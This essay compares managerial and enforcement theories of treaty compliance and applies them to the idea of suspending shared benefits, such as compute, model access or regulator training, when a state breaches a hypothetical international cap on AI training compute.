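# Managerial and enforcement theories of treaty compliance, applied to suspending benefits under an AI agreement

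## AI limits, shared benefits and the two explanations of breach

Treaty compliance is the degree to which states do what their treaties require. Scholars of international law and international relations have two main explanations for breaches. Managerial theorists hold that most breaches come from unclear rules, slow change or lack of capacity (the money, staff, skills, laws and administrative reach needed to comply), and that the best response is help, clarification and openness. Enforcement theorists hold that states breach when they gain from it, so a demanding treaty needs penalties that outweigh the gains. The two groups disagree most sharply over a state that receives technical or financial help under a treaty and then breaks it. A managerial theorist would usually continue the help, while an enforcement theorist sees it as something the other parties can withhold.

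Researchers have begun to propose AI treaties that could raise this problem. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 for states to limit or supervise the development of the most advanced models. Some proposals in this literature also call for joint research and shared benefits. The review gives three reasons why researchers want an international agreement rather than separate national laws: the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so monitoring requires cooperation; harm from AI crosses borders; and states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety.

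### Parties, compliance and breach

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) takes its definition of a treaty from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which defines one as "an international agreement, concluded between states in written form and governed by international law". A party is a state that has accepted a treaty as binding. As a rule, international law binds states only with their consent.

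A party complies with a treaty when its conduct matches what the treaty requires, and breaches it when its conduct falls short, whatever the reason. A breach is deliberate if the government could have avoided it but chose to commit or tolerate it. It is involuntary if the government tried to comply and could not, or misread an unclear rule in good faith. Tolerated breaches matter for AI because the forbidden act would often be a company's. A government breaches deliberately if it knows of an illegal project in a private data centre and does nothing, but not if its inspectors searched in earnest and never found the project.

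Compliance differs from effectiveness, which is how far a treaty reduces the problem that led states to negotiate it. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the International Whaling Convention. Its parties complied fully with the quotas that its commission set, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high. Chayes and Chayes still think compliance is worth studying in its own right, and they accept it as a fair first approximation of effectiveness because negotiators ordinarily write a treaty to produce behaviour they expect to ease the problem. How good the approximation is depends on the number in the rule, however, and in an AI agreement that number is likely to become outdated.

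### A limit on training compute

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous amount of arithmetic over data, which they count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a basic calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A training compute cap limits the total FLOP that anyone may use to train one model.

Scholefield and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act places general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) in a special class of models "with systemic risk". Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days without a pause. The Act imposes extra duties above its threshold, whereas a cap in the strict sense would forbid training above it. Most of the treaty proposals in the review set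 their first threshold lower than the European one.

Compute is attractive to limit for two reasons. More training compute tends to go with more capable models, which can be more dangerous. Compute is also physical and comes from a small number of suppliers. Scholefield and colleagues cite earlier research that describes it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". "Excludable" means that a supplier or a government can keep someone from having it, which also matters for suspending benefits. The link between compute and danger is looser than a cap would ideally need, because it rests only on observed regularities, and some researchers would prefer to combine several measures.

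Researchers disagree about whether a model's computation total should cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from a mass of data, or also later improvements and the computation used to run the finished model. Unless the treaty settled the point, two parties could train identical models and report different totals in good faith.

AI limits have a version of the whaling problem. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses a cap on training compute as his model of an AI limit. He observes that even a cap below what developers commonly use would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. Every party could therefore obey the cap while models became as dangerous as those it was meant to prevent. Drafters know this and provide for revision; the suggestions in Scholefield and colleagues'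 review range from annual meetings to reassessment every couple of months. Frequent revision would keep the cap up to date, but it would also give national regulators a changing rule to follow, and a slow administration could breach the agreement simply by being a few months behind.

### Where international agreements stand in December 2026

Caps of this kind remain proposals. Finke has to assume that the NATO members and China have signed his agreement in order to ask how it might end. Governments have produced many other texts on AI, including the OECD's AI Principles of 2019, the G7's Hiroshima Process of 2023 and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of 2024. Scholefield and colleagues judged in their 2025 review that many of these initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The Council of Europe's text is a full treaty, but it covers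 human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not cap training.

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, within their existing trade consultations, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. Afterwards, the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The next round was scheduled for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話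 登場* (UDN). Public reports do not make clear whether it took place.

The most concrete product so far is a planned channel through which each government could warn the other of a serious AI incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Even this modest channel requires some capacity. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other, and would probably need technical staff. A government without a domestic reporting system could promise to give warning and then fail to do so because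 it never learned of the incident.

A second understanding followed on 19 November, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. The understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so it falls outside the Vienna Convention's definition of a treaty. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments have also yet to decide which operations count as major. Without a text, an outsider could hardly tell a breach from a difference of interpretation.

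None of these announced results limits the training of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Current politics give little reason to expect an early change. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. It also reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Because no cap is in force between the two leading developers, there are no breaches to study, and evidence about how states would behave under a cap has to come from treaties on other subjects.

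### What the parties would share, and could suspend

A state that accepts a cap gives something up, and it may want something in return. An agreement could offer four kinds of benefit:

- **Computing power:** subsidised or reserved time on advanced chips, for use below the cap.
- **Model access:** the right to use advanced models that the state could not build for itself.
- **Safety tools:** software and methods for testing models, securing them against theft and keeping track of chips.
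- **Training for regulators:** courses, visiting experts and practice inspections for the officials who enforce the cap at home.

Little of this exists between the United States and China. The closest thing is a hope Bessent expressed in November to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

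Benefit suspension is the temporary withdrawal of goods, services or rights that a state receives as a party to an agreement. It differs from expulsion because the state remains a party and can get the benefits back. It also differs from an ordinary trade restriction, such as the one the US Commerce Department imposed on 16 November 2026. The Straits Times reported that the department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. China had no treaty right to those chips, so the measure was not a benefit suspension, but it shows that a government can withhold access to computing power.

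Suspending benefits would fill a gap in the responses that writers on AI agreements usually consider. Finke finds two in the literature. In one, a violation leads to sanctions or a referral to the United Nations Security Council, as with other treaties. In the other, the signatories hold keys to each other's AI hardware and can halt a violator's work by withholding them. Finke assumes that no such keys exist and that material penalties would be minor for great powers, so the main reason to comply is to avoid damage to reputation. Withdrawing a benefit would add a material penalty without requiring a Security Council vote or control over the violator's hardware. The penalty would be larger the more the state wanted the benefit.

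The purpose of the suspended benefit also matters. Compliance assistance is technical or financial help that enables a state to meet its treaty duties, such as training inspectors or building a chip registry, which records who holds advanced chips and where. A general benefit, such as subsidised computing power for research, is not needed for compliance. Suppose a state with three large data centres and no agency able to inspect them joins a cap. The other parties train twenty inspectors, supply the software for a chip registry and give the state's universities free computing time. A company in one of the data centres then trains a model above the cap. If the other parties respond by ending the free computing time, researchers lose something they value, but the inspectors can keep working. Withdrawing the training and software would disable the office responsible for finding the illegal model.

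Some benefits could be either general benefits or compliance assistance, depending on how they are used. Access to an advanced model is a general benefit to a hospital, but it is compliance assistance to a regulator who needs the model to learn how to test others like it. Parties that wanted to suspend one kind of benefit and keep the other would have to set them up from the start as separate programmes with separate budgets.

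### Two theories of why states breach

*On Compliance* is the founding article of managerial theory. Chayes and Chayes assume that states have a general propensity to keep their treaties. They acknowledge that neither this assumption nor the realist view that states keep their word only when it suits them can be proved, but they adopt it because it is more useful for finding ways to improve compliance. They argue that states often fail to comply without having deliberately decided that a violation serves their interests. The more usual causes are unclear rules, lack of capacity and the time that change takes. They consider military and economic sanctions costly, hard to mobilise and of doubtful effect. Managerial theorists prefer to clarify the rules, help states that are struggling to comply and make every party's conduct transparent.

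The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom published the enforcement reply, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, in 1996. They accepted that states mostly comply, but argued that high compliance may only reflect shallow treaties, which require little beyond what states would have done anyway. A treaty's depth of cooperation is how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise do. Deeper treaties give states more to gain by cheating, so the penalty has to grow with the gain. A cap that held back a state's leading AI companies would be deep by this measure.

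For an AI agreement, the dispute comes down to which account fits the breaches that would actually occur under an AI limit, and whether suspending benefits would damage the capacity that compliance needs. If a breach is deliberate, suspension penalizes the government's decision, and it may decide differently next time. An involuntary breach involves no decision to deter, and taking away compliance assistance makes the next breach more likely. The choice is harder when a government knowingly let a favoured company exceed the cap but relies on foreign help to police all the others. Suspending that help would punish the government's decision but also leave its inspectors unable to monitor the other companies.

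## Why states may breach without choosing to: the managerial theory

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes developed managerial theory after serving in the US government, he as legal adviser to the State Department and she as under secretary of the Air Force. They set out the theory in *On Compliance* in 1993 and expanded it in a 1995 book, *The New Sovereignty*. They draw most of their examples from arms control and environmental treaties, and they focus on what officials should do once a treaty is in force.

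### A working assumption and its three grounds

International lawyers often repeat Louis Henkin's remark that almost all nations obey almost all of international law almost all of the time. Chayes and Chayes know of no evidence for it and doubt that anyone could collect any. They ask how a researcher should weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey and Jordan against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Iraq's record looks good if each peaceful year on each border counts as an act of compliance, but terrible if only the invasions count.

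The opposite view is just as hard to prove. Realists since Machiavelli have held that rulers keep their word only while it serves their interests, and modern realists count a good reputation among those interests. An analyst can then find an interest behind nearly any act of compliance, and no observation could count against the view. Chayes and Chayes therefore call the two positions "competing heuristic assumptions". They prefer their own because the realist one leads people who want to improve compliance to focus almost entirely on sanctions and neglect the routine institutions that secure most of it.

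They give three reasons to find that propensity plausible, the first of which is efficiency. Policy analysis takes officials' scarce time, so a government does not reassess whether each treaty serves its interests every time the treaty applies. It saves effort by following the rule unless there is convincing evidence that circumstances have changed. Bureaucracies also run on routines, and an official who proposes to break a treaty has to win over colleagues who would follow it by default. This reason is weaker for a rule that changes often, as a cap on training compute might, because each revision gives the government a reason to reconsider.

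The second ground for expecting compliance is that treaties tend to serve the interests of the states that join them. States need not join treaties that do not suit them, and negotiation usually adjusts the text to suit them better. Before the talks on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, the State Department cleared the American position with many other bodies, including the Commerce and Energy departments, the Environmental Protection Agency and NASA. Negotiations can last for years, and governments sometimes change their minds about their interests during them. The officials who negotiate may also have to run the agreement afterwards, and would find breaches of their own rules embarrassing. Chayes and Chayes conclude that if breaches of a treaty are endemic, the original bargain probably failed to reflect the parties' interests.

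The third ground is norms. Governments accept that treaties bind them, and Chayes and Chayes think the best circumstantial evidence of this is the care states put into drafting them. Their other example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. Without the treaty, a Soviet missile defence would have drawn a limited American response, but building the same system in violation of the treaty would have provoked hostility across the whole relationship. An enforcement theorist could accept this example too, since the other side's reaction is what would hurt the violator.

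### Unclear rules

Chayes and Chayes think that apparent breaches come more often from ambiguous treaty terms, limited capacity or the time governments need to make changes than from a decision to break the treaty. They accept that there are infrequent exceptions. Governments sometimes break treaties deliberately, especially when circumstances have changed greatly since the bargain, and some sign human rights treaties to please an audience, with little intention of carrying them out.

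Ambiguity arises because drafters cannot foresee every case, and because they sometimes settle a disagreement with words that each side can read differently. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be "along the periphery" of the national territory and to face outward. A radar deep inland could have helped guide a missile defence. The Soviet Union built Pechora-type radars up to 400 kilometres from the border, and it is arguable whether that distance is still on the periphery of such a large country. No court had compulsory jurisdiction, so each side could keep to its own reading.

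Chayes and Chayes treat the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk as the one clear violation in the long list of arms control charges that Washington made each year, and the rest as contestable. The radar stood about 700 kilometres from the Mongolian border, the nearest one, and pointed north-east across Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. After years of argument, some of it at the highest level, the government admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

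Together, the two cases are awkward for the theory. Some observers suspected that the Soviet Union used the Pechora sites to test how much the United States would tolerate, and that American silence encouraged it to build at Krasnoyarsk. Chayes and Chayes report this as speculation. If the suspicion is right, an unclear rule and a patient treaty partner helped produce a deliberate breach.

The United States also acted close to the limits of its arms control agreements. While modifying missile silos, it covered them with opaque shelters, although the SALT I agreement of 1972 banned deliberate concealment from the other side's satellites and other monitoring equipment. Under President Reagan, Defense Department lawyers checked each proposed test of a space-based missile defence against detailed internal rules. They usually approved a test because the item had some design limit, such as low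 power, that kept it from working as a forbidden component. Outsiders could not necessarily see those limits, and the rules were secret, so the Soviet Union could not see that the United States was acting in good faith. Chayes and Chayes believe that the lawyers applied the rules conscientiously, but they doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

More detailed drafting helps only up to a point. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had five articles, while the later Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) was as thick as a telephone book. A long list of forbidden acts can imply that anything not listed is allowed, and if only a few experts understand a text, they can manipulate it.

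### Refraining and regulating

The argument about capacity distinguishes two kinds of obligation. The first requires a government only to refrain from doing something. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, for example, forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Only states carry out such tests, so any government can comply by not conducting them, however poor the state or weak its administration, and a shortage of inspectors would not excuse a breach.

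A treaty that requires a state to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent binds only the state, but the emissions come from power stations, cars and factories. The government has to pass a law or decree, write detailed regulations, find out who is emitting and make them stop. Each step takes money, technical judgement and trained staff. Chayes and Chayes suggest that a state may be "in compliance" once it has taken the formal legislative and administrative steps, and that it is perhaps fair to hold a state responsible for failing to take them. Whether emissions then fall depends on how well the whole domestic system works.

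States can also lack the capacity to meet obligations that concern only their own property. In the 1980s the Soviet Union could presumably have destroyed the nuclear weapons that START later required it to destroy. After it broke up, some of its successor states may have lacked the knowledge or resources to destroy them.

A training cap has elements of both kinds. A government could keep its own laboratories below the limit by refraining from larger training runs, but it would have to regulate private developers. After a breach, the other parties could therefore start by asking whose computers were used for the training.

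Wealthy states can also breach an agreement without choosing to. Nuclear supplier states had agreed not to export sensitive technology to states without nuclear weapons, and each enforced the agreement through its own export controls. International inspectors in Iraq nevertheless found that the country's weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany. Chayes and Chayes choose this case because those two governments presumably had as much will and ability to control exports as any.

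Their main evidence about poorer states comes from the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Parties had to report their annual consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), one group of these chemicals. Four years after the signing, only about half of the members had fully complied. An expert group on reporting, set up by the parties, found that most of the states that did not report were developing countries, and that most of these could not do so without technical help. The protocol was also the first treaty whose parties agreed to give developing countries significant help with the extra costs of complying. According to Chayes and Chayes, the parties and the secretariat worked hard to improve reporting and had some success. The parties also developed a formal procedure for non-compliance.

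This is good evidence that incapacity can cause widespread breach. It is weaker evidence about demanding rules, because a government gains little by failing to file a form. Chayes and Chayes say that failure to report usually reflects either a weak bureaucracy or a low domestic priority. Outsiders can easily confuse the two, but a low priority is partly a choice.

### The time that change takes

The third cause is delay. The changes a treaty requires in industry or administration take time, so a survey in any one year may make compliance look worse than it is. Drafters often allow for this. START spread its reductions over seven years, in phases of three, two and two, and the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries special treatment.

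Parties can also allow for delay by starting with a weak treaty and strengthening it. The ozone convention of 1985 required little more than cooperating on research and exchanging information. The Montreal Protocol then set a 50 per cent cut in CFC consumption from 1986 levels, to take effect by 2000. In 1990 the parties replaced the cut with a complete phase-out by the same date. This gradual approach gave weaker administrations time to prepare and let governments accept tougher limits as the scientific evidence grew.

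Human rights treaties are the extreme case, since many states have ratified them and then failed to comply. Chayes and Chayes see these treaties as the start of a process that may take a very long time, and credit them with helping to bring down authoritarian governments in Latin America and Eastern Europe in the 1980s. But without a deadline, almost any breach can be excused as a delay. The managerial argument is stronger for treaties like START, where the parties agreed on dates in advance and can see who has missed them.

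### Why a cause can also be a defence

Chayes and Chayes describe ambiguity, incapacity and delay as causes of non-compliance, but say a lawyer would find it more illuminating to call them defences. In law, a defence is a reason that excuses or justifies what looks at first like a breach. Suppose a party to the Montreal Protocol files no report and explains that it has nobody who can collect the figures. If the other parties accept the explanation, then strictly speaking there has been no violation. The state must have acted in good faith, so a government that had the figures and hid them could not use the same defence. Courts seldom hear these arguments, but diplomats make them in much the same form at meetings of the parties.

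The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows parties to suspend a treaty, in whole or in part, in response to a material breach, but they lose that ground if they accept a defence that no violation occurred. In the review essay *Who Killed Sovereignty*, Perez (1996) argues that *The New Sovereignty* moves away from this legal approach. Traditional lawyers ask whether a defence defeats the other side's right to respond, whereas the book treats the same facts as problems for the treaty's members to manage together.

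The legal approach makes breaches harder to count, because a case is no longer a violation once the parties accept an excuse for it. Two researchers could agree on every fact about a treaty and still report very different compliance rates, depending on whether they counted the excused cases as violations.

### How much compliance is enough

Defences concern a single state. For the treaty as a whole, Chayes and Chayes ask whether compliance is at an "acceptable" level, which they compare to compliance with a speed limit. The average driver on an American interstate highway may go ten miles an hour over the limit, and the police rarely bother with anyone in that range. The authorities want to keep speeding within bounds, not to stop every case.

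The acceptable level of compliance depends on what the parties would lose through a breach. Security treaties should need the strictest compliance because the parties could lose so much, and this is partly true in practice. In the 1970s, for example, the United States pressured South Korea and Taiwan into dropping plans for reprocessing plants, which can extract plutonium from used nuclear fuel. Yet the ABM Treaty stayed in force throughout the dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The radar was a serious breach, but it left intact the basic bargain that neither side would deploy a missile defence beyond what the treaty allowed.

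A lawful act can threaten a treaty more than a breach does. In 1989 the parties to the convention on trade in endangered species banned the commercial ivory trade after the number of East African elephants fell steeply. The convention allowed any party to opt out of the ban, but Japan was a major ivory trader, and the ban would have had little effect if Japan had opted out. The United States hinted at trade sanctions, and the parties threatened not to hold their next meeting in Kyoto. Japan then accepted the ban.

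Chayes and Chayes argue that political bargaining among the parties determines the acceptable level of compliance. An economist might instead have the parties increase enforcement spending until the last unit costs as much as the extra compliance is worth, but Chayes and Chayes reply that nobody can measure either quantity. Their account is realistic, but the level the parties accept may not be safe. The speed-limit comparison also assumes that the harm from breaches builds up gradually. It would fit a training cap badly if a single model above the limit could do the damage the cap was meant to prevent.

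### Helping and persuading

The remedies follow from the causes of breach. Better procedures for settling disputes deal with ambiguity, and technical and financial help deals with a lack of capacity. Transparency makes national policies more likely to move towards the agreed standard over time.

Chayes and Chayes combine these remedies in a process they call jawboning, in which the other parties keep pressing a state to explain and change its conduct. They examine the state's reasons, clarify the rule if it was unclear, and can offer staff or money if the state lacked them. Each response removes an excuse, and a government with none left must either comply or openly defy the treaty. Chayes and Chayes say that even powerful states find this position very uncomfortable, and they cite Krasnoyarsk as an example.

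In the managerial theory, help therefore also serves to distinguish involuntary breaches from deliberate ones. A state that receives inspectors and software and still fails to enforce its rules can no longer say that it lacked them. If the other parties cut off the help at the first breach, the state can use that excuse again. But the process is slow. The Krasnoyarsk dispute took years, a delay the United States could tolerate because an unfinished radar posed little immediate danger.

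Changing the rule can also work better than arguing about it. From 1954, treaties on oil pollution limited how much oil a tanker could discharge with its ballast water, the water that keeps an empty ship stable. Stricter limits achieved little because nobody could watch captains at sea. In 1978 the parties began to require separate ballast tanks on new ships, which kept oil and ballast water from mixing. The tanks were expensive for shipowners, but port authorities could easily check for them, and compliance came close to 100 per cent. This happened because captains no longer decided on each voyage whether to comply, not because of sanctions or aid to struggling states.

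### The case against sanctions, including suspension

Chayes and Chayes would reserve coercion for egregious cases. In the opening part of *The New Sovereignty*, they review military and economic sanctions under treaties, sanctions that affect a state's membership, and unilateral sanctions. They conclude that the power to impose sanctions is "rarely granted by treaty, rarely used when granted" and probably ineffective when used. Sanctions place a heavy burden on the states that impose them and usually need a great power to lead. Great powers lead only when they care enough, so similar breaches meet with different responses and the penalties start to look illegitimate.

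Membership sanctions are the sanctions most relevant to suspending benefits. In the encyclopedia entry *Membership sanctions*, Buscemi (2025) describes them as depriving a member of the rights, privileges and benefits of membership. Expulsion is the most severe. Milder forms include suspending certain rights or interrupting an organisation's services, and suspending benefits under an AI agreement would be among these milder forms.

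Such measures can be hard to use. At the United Nations, the General Assembly can suspend or expel a member only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto the proposal, as McWhinney (1976) explains in *Credentials of State Delegations to the U.N.* That obstacle comes from the UN Charter, though, and an AI agreement could adopt a different voting rule. The general verdict in *The New Sovereignty* is also out of date in one respect. According to *Outcasting the Aggressor*, an article on excluding states from international institutions, regional organisations have increasingly used such sanctions against members accused of unconstitutional changes of government or gross human rights violations.

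More frequent use of membership sanctions does not prove that they work. The political scientists Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that suspension from an international organisation has negative consequences, but does not by itself affect a country's political institutions, including its level of democracy. This partly supports Chayes and Chayes's doubts. However, restoring democracy may require rulers to give up power, and a government might give way more easily over a single data centre.

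*The New Sovereignty* argues that sovereignty now consists less in freedom to act alone than in "membership in reasonably good standing" in the organisations through which states manage their common affairs. It treats the need for good standing as the main pressure on states to comply. If that is true, a threat to a state's standing ought to be powerful, which is a further difficulty for the book's verdict against sanctions. The two claims are compatible if the pressure comes mostly from having to explain oneself to the other members, since an expelled state no longer has to. That reading would count against expulsion but much less against withholding a particular benefit from a state that remains a member.

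In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) take a more favourable view of exclusion. They describe denying a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation and membership as a form of law enforcement in its own right that needs no police or army. They find domestic examples throughout history, from medieval Iceland to modern public law. These examples show that withholding benefits is a familiar way to enforce a law, but they do not show how often it changes a state's conduct.

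Perez uses North Korea to argue that the managerial and enforcement approaches need each other. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, delayed the required inspection agreement until 1992, and gave notice of withdrawal in 1993 when inspectors asked to see two suspect sites. In a 1994 deal, the United States promised to arrange for new power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, and North Korea agreed to freeze its existing reactors and later dismantle them. Secretary of State Warren Christopher told the Senate that the sensitive nuclear parts would arrive only after North Korea had fully met its inspection duties. The deal thus offered help but withheld the most valuable part until then. It later collapsed, and North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, so the case shows that negotiators can combine the two approaches, but not that doing so works.

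### What could count against the theory

Chayes and Chayes say that no count of breaches could refute their assumption that states generally tend to comply with treaties. They chose the assumption because it is useful, so the fair test is whether people who act on it get better results. It would fail that test if governments relied on help and persuasion and breaches continued until someone threatened a penalty.

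Some of Chayes and Chayes's own cases suggest that threats of sanctions can work. After what they call "fruitless exhortation" in the whaling commission, the United States threatened trade sanctions, and Japan joined a temporary moratorium on whaling. Threats also helped to secure the ivory ban. Chayes and Chayes could answer that these cases were exceptional, but they do not say in advance which cases are exceptional. Without such a rule, a defender of the theory can dismiss any success of sanctions as an exception.

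The claim that most breaches are not deliberate is different, because evidence could refute it. Researchers can check whether states with strong administrations breach less often, whether breaches end when help arrives, and whether they are most common where states gain most from cheating. Later scholars have tested the three causes statistically. In 1993 Chayes and Chayes had less evidence and appealed largely to "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs". The breaches diplomats know about are also unrepresentative, since a government that cheats on purpose has more reason to hide it than one that has missed a deadline.

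The scope of the claim is also uncertain. Perez quotes the book as blaming most non-compliance on "the lack of capability or clarity or priority". But a government that could enforce a rule and puts its inspectors to other work has made a choice. By the definition used here, its breach is deliberate if it knew what would follow and could have prevented it. Counting low priority as a managerial cause makes the theory fit more cases, including some breaches that a penalty might have prevented.

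Perez's own objection is that the book treats states as if they were persons who feel obliged to obey the law. The book calls this a simplifying assumption in a footnote but, he complains, never discusses its limits. Those limits matter for the efficiency argument, which depends on officials following rules by default and on opponents of a treaty having to persuade them. That describes Washington better than a government where one leader can overrule every ministry. Perez also doubts that the managerial approach can settle conflicts over basic values. Some members of the whaling commission wanted to preserve whales so that hunting could resume, while others thought commercial whaling was wrong. Neither clearer rules nor more technical help would have resolved that disagreement.

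Chayes and Chayes cite a survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. They offer the small number as a sign that wilful violation is rare. It may equally mean that the United States seldom accepted commitments that would become inconvenient, which is the starting point for the enforcement theorists' objection about selection.

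## Why demanding treaties may need penalties: the enforcement theory

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make the selection objection in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They argue that states' choice of which treaties to sign distorts the compliance record that managerial theorists rely on.

### High compliance and easy treaties

Downs and colleagues use an imaginary school board member to illustrate the problem. She wants to cut spending on music and distrusts a teacher who claims that cuts harm school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a rival district that has kept its music budget. She counts the mistakes, finds few in either district, and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces, playing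 Haydn instead of Mahler or Stravinsky. She can't tell whether rehearsals matter from the number of mistakes unless she also measures the difficulty of the music.

States rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect members to keep breaking, so the treaties that researchers can study are not a fair sample of the treaties that states could have made. This is a form of selection bias. A high compliance rate in such a sample could mean either that states will keep any treaty without the threat of a penalty, or that they sign only treaties that need no such threat.

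Both schools hold that treaties tend to suit the states that join them. Chayes and Chayes count this among their reasons to expect compliance, but Downs and colleagues caution against extrapolating from such compliance to more demanding treaties. By their reasoning, a good record under the planned US-Chinese channel for AI incidents would be weak evidence that the two governments would comply with a cap on training compute, which would demand far more of both.

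### Measuring depth

To correct for selection, a researcher needs a measure of how difficult each treaty is, and Downs and colleagues use depth of cooperation. In principle, a treaty's depth is the share of the benefits of perfect cooperation in its field that it achieves. Those benefits are hard to identify, so Downs and colleagues instead measure how far the treaty departs from what states would have done without it, such as the gap between the tariff or pollution level it permits and the level that would otherwise have existed.

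Nobody can observe the second level, so researchers estimate it by using the situation at the time of signing or by projecting the trend from earlier years. The choice can completely change how much the treaty appears to require. Suppose a country emits 100 units of a pollutant, its emissions are already falling by 5 units a year, and it signs a treaty that requires it to reach 75 units in five years. The treaty requires a 25% cut from the level at signing, but no cut beyond what the trend would already produce. Downs and colleagues admit that both estimates are crude.

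Depth raises the need for penalties only where a state can gain by cheating. No bank or government gains by ignoring the common rules for transfers between states, because the transfers would fail. Downs and colleagues treat tariffs, by contrast, as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat.

### A repeated tariff game

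Downs and colleagues model two states that trade with each other over many periods and choose their tariffs in each one. They assume that interest groups reward governments for protecting domestic producers. Without a treaty, both states set tariffs of 100 per cent. The states can agree to an equal cut of any size, and a cheater can exceed the agreed tariff by a little or a lot. If one state cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a fixed number of periods, and both return to 100 per cent tariffs. The harshest punishment, known as the grim strategy, is to abandon the treaty permanently.

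A state tempted to cheat weighs one period of extra gain against losing the treaty's benefits later. The discount factor in the model is 0.95, so a benefit in the next period is worth 95 per cent of the same benefit now. In each period of punishment, the cheater loses the benefit the treaty would have brought it. At the moment of cheating, the loss from two periods of punishment is therefore worth 0.95 + 0.95², or about 1.85 times one period's treaty benefit. The loss from permanent punishment is worth 0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 19 times that benefit.

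A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds only if cheating is punished for two periods. Deeper cuts require longer punishments, and permanent punishment can sustain cuts of up to 37.19 per cent. Beyond that, a state gains more from one period of cheating than from the whole future of the treaty, so the threat of ending the treaty would not deter it from cheating. The other state would have to add a further penalty.

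The temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefit because each state starts at 100 per cent, the tariff that suits it best given the other's. Lowering it by a point or two does the state little harm, just as a few steps from the top of a rounded hill take a walker down very little. Each further point does more harm than the last, so a state that has cut its tariff a long way has much to gain by raising it again. Each point of the other state's cut, meanwhile, is worth roughly the same. The approximation that Downs and colleagues give for tariffs near the starting level implies that the gain from cheating grows with the square of the cut, so doubling a small cut roughly doubles the treaty's benefit but quadruples the temptation to break it.

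The exact percentages depend on the example's assumptions and are not estimates for any real trade treaty. A government that cared less about the future would need a harsher penalty to keep it to the same tariff cut. In the model, each government fully controls its own tariff, so every breach is deliberate. The model can explain why deliberate breaches become more tempting as treaties deepen, but it is not evidence of how many real breaches are deliberate.

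### Matching the penalty to the gain

A penalty deters a breach only if the violator would lose at least as much from the penalty as it would gain from the breach. Downs and colleagues reject two standards that might seem fairer: answering a trade restriction with an equal restriction, and making the violator suffer as much as its victim. Suppose a state saves $20 million by ignoring a pollution treaty and does $5 million of damage to its neighbour. A penalty of $5 million would match the neighbour's loss but leave the violator $15 million better off. If the state instead saved $5 million and did $20 million of damage, a penalty of just over $5 million would deter the breach, despite being far less than the damage.

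In this theory, the size of a penalty matters more than who imposes it. Downs and colleagues suspect that loosely organised penalties, such as one state's trade measures or a threat to stop cooperating on another subject, may work better than a joint response that every member has to support.

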